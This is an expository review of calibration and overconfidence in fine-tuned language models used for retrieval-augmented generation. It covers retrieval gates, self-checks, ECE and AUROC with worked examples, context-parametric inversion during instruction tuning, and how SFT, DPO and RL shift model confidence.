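# Overconfident fine-tuned language models and the limits of self-checking in retrieval-augmented generation

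## How retrieval-augmented answering works and where confidence enters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a search system and a language model. The search system finds documents relevant to the question, software adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. The model is called the generator, and the text that accompanies the question is called its context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named the method and described it as combining two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Non-parametric memory is an outside collection of documents, which people can inspect, and replace when the facts change.

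In the simplest systems, the language model only writes the answer, but in many current ones it also helps determine whether to search, how much weight the retrieved text gets relative to what the model learned in training, and whether the finished answer passes a final check. Each of these steps can depend on the model's confidence. An overconfident model, whose confidence exceeds its accuracy, may therefore fail to use documents that would have corrected it. This is a particular concern for models with extra training in one field, such as medicine, because that training could raise confidence faster than accuracy.

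### Where the generator's memory comes from

A generator acquires its parametric knowledge in stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and the model learns most of what it can recall at this stage. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good responses, which teaches the model to answer requests. Domain fine-tuning is further training on material from one field, such as medical textbooks, journal articles and exam questions. It can start from a pretrained model or an instruction-tuned one, so two "medical models" may have been trained quite differently, and a finding about a general instruction-tuned model might not hold for either.

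All of these training stages alter the same weights, and the knowledge stored in those weights stops changing when training ends. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which the model itself directs the search, gives this as a basic reason for adding retrieval.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks at what age an adult at average risk should start screening for colorectal cancer. In the United States the answer is 45. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) lowered the starting age from 50, which it had recommended in 2016, to 45 in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021), and the American Cancer Society (2026) reaffirmed 45 in May. But years of earlier text give the age as 50, and a model may have learned that. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of outdated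 knowledge in cancer care, where a model can keep recommending treatments that current guidelines no longer support.

The first step is the retrieval gate, the rule or learned signal that determines whether to search. Some systems have no gate and search every time. Others search when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, or leave the choice to the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for a search function that developers can attach to its Claude models, describes a gate of the last kind. Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts. The screening question is hard to classify because it looks like an established fact, but the right answer changed in 2021.

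If the gate opens, the code around the model passes a query to the search system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Dense retrieval converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers (embeddings) and returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Sparse retrieval matches words. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes hybrids of the two, as well as rerankers, which are second models that sort the candidates more precisely by scoring each pair of query and passage directly. None of these methods guarantees that the returned document is current. The 2016 and 2021 recommendations use nearly the same vocabulary, so a system that ranks by similarity alone could return either.

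In the next step, reading, the harness puts the passages into the context beside the question, and the generator processes everything at once. The passages and the generator's weights together determine each token of the answer. Even the current USPSTF statement can mislead at this step. Its first line recommends screening for everyone aged 50 to 75, and only the second, with a lower grade, adds people aged 45 to 49. A passage that ends after the first line would seem to confirm 50 as the starting age.

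The generator then writes its answer, perhaps with citations, and some systems check it before the user sees it. In a self-check, the model that wrote the answer also judges it. An external check uses something else, such as a separate grader model or a rule that tests whether the answer's key figure appears in the cited passage. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a single model to do the gating, answering and grading. A failed check can send the system back to search again. Mishra and colleagues note that in fixed pipelines, which lack such a loop, a mistake at one stage carries into the next.

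### Three failures that produce the same wrong answer

Suppose the model's memory holds 50 and the user receives the answer 50. At least three different faults could have produced that answer, and the user cannot tell which from the answer alone.

If the system skipped retrieval, the log contains the answer but no query or documents. A developer could change the gate to force a search for every question about guidelines, or to require more confidence before the model answers without searching. A better search index would not help, because no search took place.

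A second possibility is that the system searched and found a passage with the right age, but the generator did not use it. In this case the log shows the query and a passage containing 45, followed by an answer of 50. More searching would not help, so the developer has to change how the model uses its context, through training or a different prompt. If the search returned only the 2016 recommendation, however, the fault is in the search system. An unused passage also does not always indicate overconfidence, because models tend to overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input, which Mishra and colleagues list among the limits of simply adding more context. Asking the same question without documents helps to separate these causes. If the model still answers 50, and with high confidence, its memory is the more likely cause.

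The self-check may also have passed a wrong answer, in which case the log contains a draft answer of 50 and a verdict approving it. This can follow either of the other faults, and it removes the last chance of catching them. Asking the model to check again may only repeat the mistake, because the same weights produce the draft and the verdict, so the natural remedy is an external check. The self-check can also go wrong because the model recognises the answer as its own. To isolate that effect, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models identical answers, once as the model's own output and once as the user's, and compared the confidence they reported.

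Commercial systems already record some of these traces. The response from Anthropic's tool includes the query, the pages found, the number of searches, and short extracts from any page the answer cites, which is enough to spot a skipped search. The tool returns the full text of the results encrypted, so a developer may have to open a page to establish that the model ignored it. Any self-check the developer has added needs to be logged separately.

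### Four combinations of memory and document

The generator should not always follow the document, because the document can be wrong. The generator's memory can also be right or wrong, which gives four cases for the screening question.

| | Document gives 45 (right) | Document gives 50 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory holds 45 (right)** | Both sources lead to the right answer | The model should keep to its memory |
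| **Memory holds 50 (wrong)** | The model should follow the document | Neither source can help; the system should search again or decline to answer |

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, want a model to answer correctly whether or not its context is correct, which they call situated faithfulness. They score it by averaging the model's accuracy with true contexts and its accuracy with false ones. A model could in principle reach 100% with true contexts, but with false ones it can do no better than its memory allows, because a wrong document cannot help with a question the model could not already answer. A model whose memory is right on 60% of questions can therefore score at most 60% with false contexts and 80% overall.

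Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, draw a similar grid but sort passages by whether they contain the right answer. Their bad case therefore includes passages that are merely useless, while Huang and colleagues assume that the context always contains some answer, true or false. When memory and passages both fail, the model in Sun and colleagues' scheme should reply that it does not know. Whether the model can answer from memory is also a matter of degree. They ask it the same question several times without passages and count the answer as known if the share of right answers exceeds a threshold.

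The bottom right cell is the most dangerous in practice because the agreement between memory and document looks like confirmation. If both have 50, a self-check that compares the answer with the passage would accept the answer. Only something outside the exchange, such as a newer document or a rule about publication dates, could expose the error.

When a model's memory and the document disagree, keeping the remembered answer can be right or wrong. The model should keep 45 if the document is outdated, but it should not keep 50 if the document is current. Context reliance, the rate at which a model answers from the supplied text when that text contradicts its memory, is therefore not enough by itself to judge whether a model behaves well. A model with a high rate corrects its outdated memories but also repeats errors from bad documents. The fault to look for is trusting either source when it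 is wrong. Because the model cannot tell which source is wrong, it needs some signal of how likely its memory is to be right.

### Measuring confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three forms of that signal: the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that a model is overconfident needs to specify the measure. Low confidence can also have different causes, including an ambiguous question. For example, a question that left out "at average risk" would have several defensible answers, because people at higher risk may need to start before 45. Finding the current guideline would not settle which answer the user wanted.

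Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers together, not of any single one. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

The usual summary number is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

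ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of zero is a perfect score. Because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between accuracy and confidence, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

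An invented example shows how the two come apart. Model A answers ten medical questions, five of them correctly, with these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

With bins 0.1 wide, five answers have confidence between 0.9 and 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.95 and four of the five are right, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The other five fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their average confidence is 0.85 and only one is right, so the gap is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.40. Model A is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 50%.

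*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a formula for AUROC that amounts to counting pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answers at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 each outrank all five wrong ones, the one at 0.91 outranks four, and the one at 0.87 outranks three. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Model A ranks its answers well even though its confidence scores are far too high, a combination that *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports in several real models.

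Subtracting 0.40 from every confidence doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. Average confidence now equals accuracy, at 50%. ECE falls only to 0.25, because the upper five answers are now underconfident (confidence 0.55, accuracy 0.80) and the lower five are still overconfident (confidence 0.45, accuracy 0.20).

Model B also gets five of ten questions right, but it gives every answer a confidence of 0.50. All ten answers land in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, and a tie usually counts as half a win, so AUROC is 0.5. Model B is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

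ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, as here, while *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. With the second method, each of Model A's ten answers would have its own bin, and its ECE would rise from 0.40 to 0.46. The difference is less extreme in real evaluations, which use far more answers, but ECE values from papers with different binning are still not strictly comparable.

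For a retrieval gate, poor ranking is the harder fault to repair. Under a rule that searches whenever confidence is below 0.80, Model A never searches, and all five of its errors reach the user. Raising the threshold to 0.90 triggers a search for five questions, including four of the five it got wrong. No threshold can do the same for Model B, because its gate would search for either every question or none. Finding the right threshold for Model A requires a set of questions with known answers. Huang and colleagues describe a related rule that keeps the model's own answer over the document's when confidence is high enough. The cut-off can be 0.5 by default, or a developer can tune it on a similar set of questions. At the default, Model A would keep its own answer all ten times.

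## Instruction tuning that first raises and then lowers reliance on supplied text

Many instructions come with text to work from, such as an article to summarise or a table to rank, so training on them should make a model better at using its context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this improvement can be partly temporary. On questions where the context contradicts the model's memory, reliance on context rises early in instruction tuning and then falls, often losing much of the early gain, while scores on ordinary benchmarks keep rising. They call this pattern context-parametric inversion. A generator can therefore finish training with better test scores but a weaker tendency to follow retrieved documents than it had partway through. They tested only general models and tracked answers, not confidence, so their results don't establish that a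 model becomes overconfident.

### The rise and the fall

Goyal and colleagues tuned three pretrained models of about 7 billion weights each (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two epochs, or passes through the data. They tested context reliance every 50 training steps. They tracked general progress on four benchmarks: GSM8k (school mathematics), MMLU (factual knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) and SQuAD, a reading test in which each passage contains the answer word for word.

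Context reliance was measured by giving models contexts that contradict what they learned in pretraining and counting how often the context's answer appeared in the output. One test uses biographies of 500 real people with names, achievements and other details swapped by a program. Another has 400 questions about invented world events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. Another passage credits the *Iliad* to Johannes Kepler. The answers appear at varied positions in these passages because earlier tests had put them at the start, which made the task easy. The last test has no document and asks for a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", so the model has to avoid the familiar ending, "fonder".

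During tuning on TULU, Llama2-7B's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the world-events test it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining, and on the quotations it rose from 40% to 70%. The same rise and fall appeared with the other models and datasets.

In this run, the model finished at 35%, slightly above the pretrained model's 30%, but it had lost most of its earlier gain. A developer who watched only the benchmarks would have had no reason to stop at the peak. Even SQuAD scores would not have revealed the decline, because the passages agree with the facts and a model that relies on memory can still do well.

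Comparing finished models can show a larger loss of reliance on supplied text. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three small general models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. When a single sentence stated a falsehood, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the pretrained models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in only 22% to 37%. When a longer passage supported the same falsehood with invented evidence, the pretrained models followed it at least 98% of the time and the tuned models 88% to 99%. Much of the loss therefore depends on how the supplied text is written. Retrieved passages are usually closer to the longer version, except for one-line search extracts, which resemble the single sentence.

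Goyal and colleagues did see a decline on full passages. The results may differ because the longer passages in Pandere and colleagues' study repeat the false answer several times, which makes it hard to miss.

### Explanations that did not hold

Goyal and colleagues tested whether context reliance fell because the model had learned facts during tuning that competed with the test passages. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention countries or their capitals, tuned Llama2-7B on the rest, and tested it with passages that gave a country the wrong capital, such as Lyon for France. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so the model came to rely more on memory even for facts that the tuning data had not covered.

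Another possible cause of the decline was that too few training examples included context, since only about 30% of Alpaca's do. But the decline persisted when the training data contained only those examples. It also appeared in training on SQuAD, where every question comes with a passage that answers it. Adding documents to the training data is therefore not enough to prevent the decline.

Overfitting does not explain the timing well, because reliance on the context often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, while benchmark scores were still improving. Explicitly asking the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the drop. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained all the weights of Llama2-7B.

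### Emmy and Einstein

The remaining explanation concerns whether a training example needs its context. For example, a context might say that Emmy loved playing the violin in her free time, with the question "What instrument did Emmy play?" The model has no information about this Emmy from pretraining, so it must use the context. Goyal and colleagues call such an example context-critical. If Emmy is replaced with Einstein, the context still contains the answer, but the model probably learned it in pretraining and could answer without the context. The loss, the error score that training reduces, depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, not on where the model found it.

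Some training examples require the context only for the start of the answer. An instruction might ask for the five top scorers from a country that the context names. During training, the model is given the correct preceding words when it predicts each word of the answer. After the first player's name, it can therefore infer the country and complete the list from memory.

To test the idea, Goyal and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was without its context, and removed the most predictable quarter of the examples. Context reliance then barely fell when they tuned on the filtered Alpaca, and did not fall at all on the filtered SQuAD. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because removing the suspected cause nearly eliminated the effect. However, the model tuned on the smaller Alpaca set scored lower on the standard benchmarks. The filter also requires a dataset that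 keeps the context separate from the question, and many instruction datasets do not.

### Why the direction changes during training

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the usual loss, the push on the score of the right word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. An example that the model gets badly wrong therefore pushes hard, and one that it has mastered hardly pushes at all. These invented numbers show the effect:

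| Stage of tuning | Emmy: p of "violin" | Emmy: push | Einstein: p of "violin" | Einstein: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Early in training, the Emmy example affects the weight updates almost five times as much as the Einstein example, and its loss can fall only if the model attends more to the context. Once the model has learned to read the context, the Emmy example has little error left, and the Einstein example has four times as much effect. The Einstein example's loss falls further if the model attends more to the word "Einstein", because the model's weights link that word to the answer more strongly than they link the context to it. Attention therefore moves back towards the subject of the question, and the model answers more from memory.

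Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context token c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores for the possible answers are a weighted sum:

z = σ(c)·v(c) + σ(s)·v(s) + σ(r)·v(r)

Here σ is the share of attention that each token receives, and v is the set of answer scores that the token contributes. In an Emmy example, only v(c) favours the right answer. In an Einstein example, both v(c) and v(s) favour it, v(s) more strongly. The proof trains only the attention, with v fixed, and assumes at least as many Emmy examples as Einstein examples. With a suitable learning rate, the first training step shifts attention towards the context and the second shifts it back towards the subject. If the context and memory then disagree at test time,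 the context's answer becomes more likely relative to the remembered one after the first step and less likely after the second.

Adding a factual question that has no context and whose answer the model already knows increases the push towards the subject and leaves the push towards the context unchanged. If training can also change v, learning from an Emmy example links the name itself to the answer. With enough repetition, the model can answer Emmy examples from the name alone, as it can with Einstein examples.

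The proof covers two training steps in a very small network, so it is only a guide to the mechanism in Llama. Goyal and colleagues did observe attention to the context rise and then fall while they tuned a Llama model on Alpaca. They draw no causal conclusion from this, because information from the context spreads into other tokens in a deep network.

Newer evidence also indicates that the effect depends on what the model has already learned. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers using on-policy distillation, in which a larger model corrects a small model's own attempts. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but on papers edited so that a different answer became correct, it fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Among questions the model got right with the original paper, it kept the old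 answer after the edit in 35.8% of cases, up from 20.1% before training.

That increase was about 5 points where the untrained model, without seeing the paper, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and about 20 points where it had the strongest. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers alone, which is closer to what Goyal and colleagues did, had a much smaller effect, and the model kept the original answer in 23.7% of cases.

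### Two remedies with limited gains

If context reliance falls because of tuning examples in which context and memory agree, a natural remedy is to add examples in which they disagree. Goyal and colleagues tried this by adding question-and-answer passages with swapped names to the tuning data, a method called counterfactual augmentation. For Alpaca, the added examples equaled 10% of the original dataset. Context reliance improved notably on the altered biographies but did not improve on the quotations. The model had learned to follow altered passages of the kind it had trained on, but this did not generalize to a different kind of conflict.

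The same addition reduced accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the altered examples discourage answers that agree with known facts, and SQuAD's answers agree with them. This would be a serious drawback for a retrieval system, because most documents in a good collection are true. In TULU, where the added examples made up only 1% of the data, SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the biographies improved only slightly and context reliance continued to decline.

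The other remedy restricts which weights can change during training. In a transformer, the query and key matrices determine where attention goes, and the value matrices determine what each attended token contributes. Since the value matrices can absorb new facts, Goyal and colleagues updated only the query and key matrices. This improved context reliance on the world-events test but not on the biographies or the quotations, and it can lower scores on standard benchmarks. Later training methods also try to reduce this trade-off.

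### Matched models trained with and without documents

Goyal and colleagues followed single training runs over time, whereas Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, compared the end points of two runs that differed in whether the examples included documents. They trained three general base models on 29,000 examples from Self-RAG's training data. In the version with documents, each relevant passage came just before the sentence of the response that it supported. The loss covered only the response, so training did not directly reward memorising the passage.

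In the Llama 3.1 model trained with documents, the context received more attention than any other part of the input for 60.6% of generated tokens. In the model trained without documents, the context received the most attention for 23.6% of tokens, and the model's own earlier output did for 51.1%.

They also ran each model on the same questions with and without documents and compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the two lists point in the same direction. The average was 0.55 for the model trained with documents and 0.83 for the other, so documents changed the internal processing of the second model much less. Neither measurement proves that a document determined the answer, but accuracy on documents that contradict the model's memory points the same way:

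| Base model | Conflicting documents: trained without | Conflicting documents: trained with | Average of 11 tests: trained without | Average of 11 tests: trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 66.5% |

Here the correct answer is the one in the document, even though it is false. The gain did not extend to HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. There, training with documents lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 60.0% to 54.2%. The advantage also narrowed as Lee and colleagues supplied more retrieved passages, perhaps because a model that relies heavily on its context is easier to distract.

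When Lee and colleagues supplied no documents, the ranking reversed and the models trained without documents did better. To find out why, they trained further models on invented facts that contradicted what the models knew. The model trained without documents memorised more of the invented facts and forgot more of the true ones than the model trained with documents. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) gives a similar account, in which informative context during training shifts learning away from storing knowledge in the model's parameters and towards relying on the context.

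An equal mix of the two kinds of example gave the best balance in a single model. Two separate models, one for questions with documents and one for questions without, averaged slightly higher, at 56.7% against 55.6%.

These results are compatible with the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw when they trained only on examples with context. Lee and colleagues did not track context reliance during training, so their better model could also have passed a peak. Their comparison shows that training with documents leads to more use of documents than training without them, but either model may have used them better at an earlier stage.

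### The chat template

Instruction tuning usually also changes the input format by adding a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Retrieved passages often go inside the user's message, so a model that gives less weight to that message will also give less weight to the passages.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, examined eight general models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion weights. In their main test, the model had to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. With the chat template, most of the instruction-tuned models made more errors than their pretrained versions. Without it, errors fell, in some cases below those of the pretrained version. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Since the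 same model did better without the template, tuning had evidently not destroyed its ability to find the sentence.

With the template, every model's attention shifted from the user's text toward the beginning of its own reply. Wang and colleagues then manually increased the attention on the user's text. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, this raised recall to 93.8%, recovering less than half of the loss, and slightly reduced accuracy on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic. The shift in attention therefore seems to explain only part of the loss in recall.

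They trace the habit to tuning examples that the model can answer without relying much on the user's text, which is close to the explanation from Emmy and Einstein. By their attention-based measure, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, depended strongly on the user's text, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. As a remedy, they added a special marker to the strongly dependent instructions during tuning and used it again at test time. For Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, recall of the hidden sentence rose from 34% to 70%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10. The changes were smaller for most other combinations of model and dataset.

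The hidden sentence doesn't contradict anything the model knows, so this test measures whether a model finds information, not which source it prefers. The template cannot explain the whole shift towards memory either. Pandere and colleagues used no template and gave the pretrained and tuned models identical inputs, yet the tuned models rejected single-sentence contradictions far more often than the pretrained models did.

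### What this suggests about closed-book domain data

Much domain fine-tuning uses closed-book questions, which come with no document. A medical example might pair the question about colorectal cancer screening with the answer "45". The model can reduce its loss on such an example only by linking the question to the answer in its weights. If the model could already answer from memory, the example pushes it towards memory and not towards the context, according to Goyal and colleagues' proof. The example also resembles the training data of Lee and colleagues' weaker readers, the models trained without documents.

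The order of training could make matters worse. Developers often train a model on textbooks and journal articles before they tune it on questions. The model then knows more of the answers, so it may no longer need the passage even when a question comes with one. Lee and colleagues placed passages in the input and found that accuracy on conflicting documents fell from 72.1% when they applied the loss to the response alone to 33.6% when they applied it to the passages as well. The model trained with no documents scored 60.7%. Training on textbooks also applies the loss to every word of the text, although without questions attached.

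It is still an inference that closed-book domain tuning weakens reliance on context, because the studies by Goyal, Lee and Wang and their colleagues all used general data. A direct test would tune one model on medical questions with passages and another on the same questions without them, then check throughout training how each responds to documents that contradict its memory. Closed-book medical tuning also only partly resembles the tuning in those studies, because many medical exam questions describe a patient in detail, and the model must read that description closely even though the medical knowledge comes from memory.

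The closest evidence from a domain-tuned model only partly supports the inference. *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) studied ClimateGPT, a version of Llama 2 further trained on climate science. The retrieved passages supported only 30% of the claims in its answers, against 48% for the general Llama 2 Chat. In one repeat of the instruction tuning, leaving out about 3,300 examples with attached passages raised the share of supported claims to 57%. In most of those examples, the passages supported only 43% of the claims in the model response, so the original tuning had trained the model on answers that went beyond the documents.

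Also removing about 8,500 open-ended climate examples without passages left support for claims almost unchanged, at 58%. If closed-book questions were the main cause, that step should have helped more. The test is limited because some 65,000 other examples remained in the mix, and because it measured support for claims rather than behaviour under contradiction. Still, the larger harm came from examples whose documents did not support the answer.

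A medically fine-tuned model can use supplied documents better than its general counterpart. In *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), Meditron3-8B, a medically tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 91.1% of health questions correctly when given a correct document, compared with 70.0% for the general model.

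## Confidence before and after fine-tuning

A model that relies on memory instead of a retrieved document does more damage if it is also overconfident in that memory. Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning causes this overconfidence. General chat models tend to be more overconfident than the pretrained models they come from, yet supervised fine-tuning on a specific task can bring confidence close to accuracy. The results differ partly because the studies used different training methods and measures of confidence, and partly because some of the training material covered what the models had already learned. Almost all the studies tested general models on general questions.

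### From base model to chat model

Developers usually turn a pretrained base model into a chat model in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which includes instruction tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

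*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) compared base and chat versions of three model families on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. The base model was better calibrated in all three families. The developers of Olmo 2 7B publish a version from each fine-tuning stage, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RL. The model was already overconfident after SFT.

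Tan and colleagues then had each base model score the answers that its chat version had written. Using these scores as the confidence lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear conversion of the chat model's final hidden states worked nearly as well for Llama, with an ECE of 0.039, so post-training had not erased the information needed for good calibration. However, base models are not well calibrated on everything. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the base model's scores lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246.

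### Supervised tuning that improved calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* reports the opposite effect of SFT. It describes further training of the chat model Qwen3-4B on the same data, with one round each of SFT, RL and DPO. The tests covered seven tasks, including yes/no questions, news classification, school mathematics and TriviaQA. For tasks with fixed labels, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For open questions, the model judged whether its own answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

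| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After further SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After further RL | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's explanation starts from the loss that SFT minimises. On average, this loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data:

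loss = −E[log π(y|x)] = KL(P_data ‖ π) + constant

Suppose that for some type of question, 70% of training examples have answer A and 30% have answer B, and the model gives A probability p. Maximum-likelihood estimation minimizes the average loss, −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model's confidence matches the data.

RL instead maximises the average reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that chooses A with probability p earns an average of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so training favours always choosing A with full confidence, even though A is right only 70% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* calls this reward exploitation. RL methods usually limit the size of each update, which slows the drift towards certainty but doesn't change its direction. DPO has a similar problem because its loss keeps falling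 as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, whatever their actual frequencies.

The paper concludes that RL and DPO made confidence less reliable, but its averages only partly support this. AUROC fell after DPO and barely changed after RL, while ECE improved after both. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is almost always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often. This explanation fits the RL average, where accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.028, but not TriviaQA, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 even though accuracy barely changed after RL. The original Qwen3-4B had already been trained with RL, so the experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair an RL-trained model than that RL damages a well-calibrated one.

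The SFT result also comes from favourable conditions. The training questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions, and the data included right and wrong answers for the model to judge. The maximum-likelihood argument for calibration applies only when the training data represent the questions the model will face, and the paper warns that confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. A medical model tuned only on questions and correct answers would not be trained to recognise its own errors.

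### What better calibration did for retrieval

*Know When You're Wrong* also tested using these confidence scores to decide when to retrieve documents for TriviaQA questions. The model first answered from memory and judged its answer. If confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, the model answered again, and the system kept the answer with higher confidence.

| Model | Threshold | Questions searched | Accuracy gain (points) |
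|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 |
| Original | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Original | Always search | 100% | 17.8 |
| After SFT | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| After SFT | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| After SFT | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| After SFT | Always search | 100% | 19.8 |

The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so changing the search threshold had little effect. On one group of questions, it was right 45% of the time with an average confidence of 1.000. After SFT, the model was right 44% of the time on a comparable group, with an average confidence of 0.457. The original model got about 46% of all questions wrong from memory, but even a threshold of 0.90 triggered a search for only 31%. At least 15% of all questions therefore received a wrong answer and no search.

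When the two models searched about equally often, the advantage of SFT was small. The original model gained 7.9 points by searching for 21.5% of questions, while the tuned model gained 8.3 points by searching for 19.4%. The main benefit was that the developer could choose how often to search. At a threshold of 0.70, the system achieved 95% of the possible gain with 58% of the searches.

### Mixed results across 216 combinations

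*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers a wider range of conditions, with six general models, three tasks (English–Afrikaans translation, reading questions from SQuAD and mathematics from GSM8K) and twelve confidence scores, making 216 combinations. Calibration, as the paper uses the term, got worse after SFT in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly).

It uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which, like AUROC, measures how well confidence scores rank answers by quality. An evaluator discards answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracks the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the ordering is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than random. The 112 declines therefore show worse ranking, which does not necessarily mean overconfidence.

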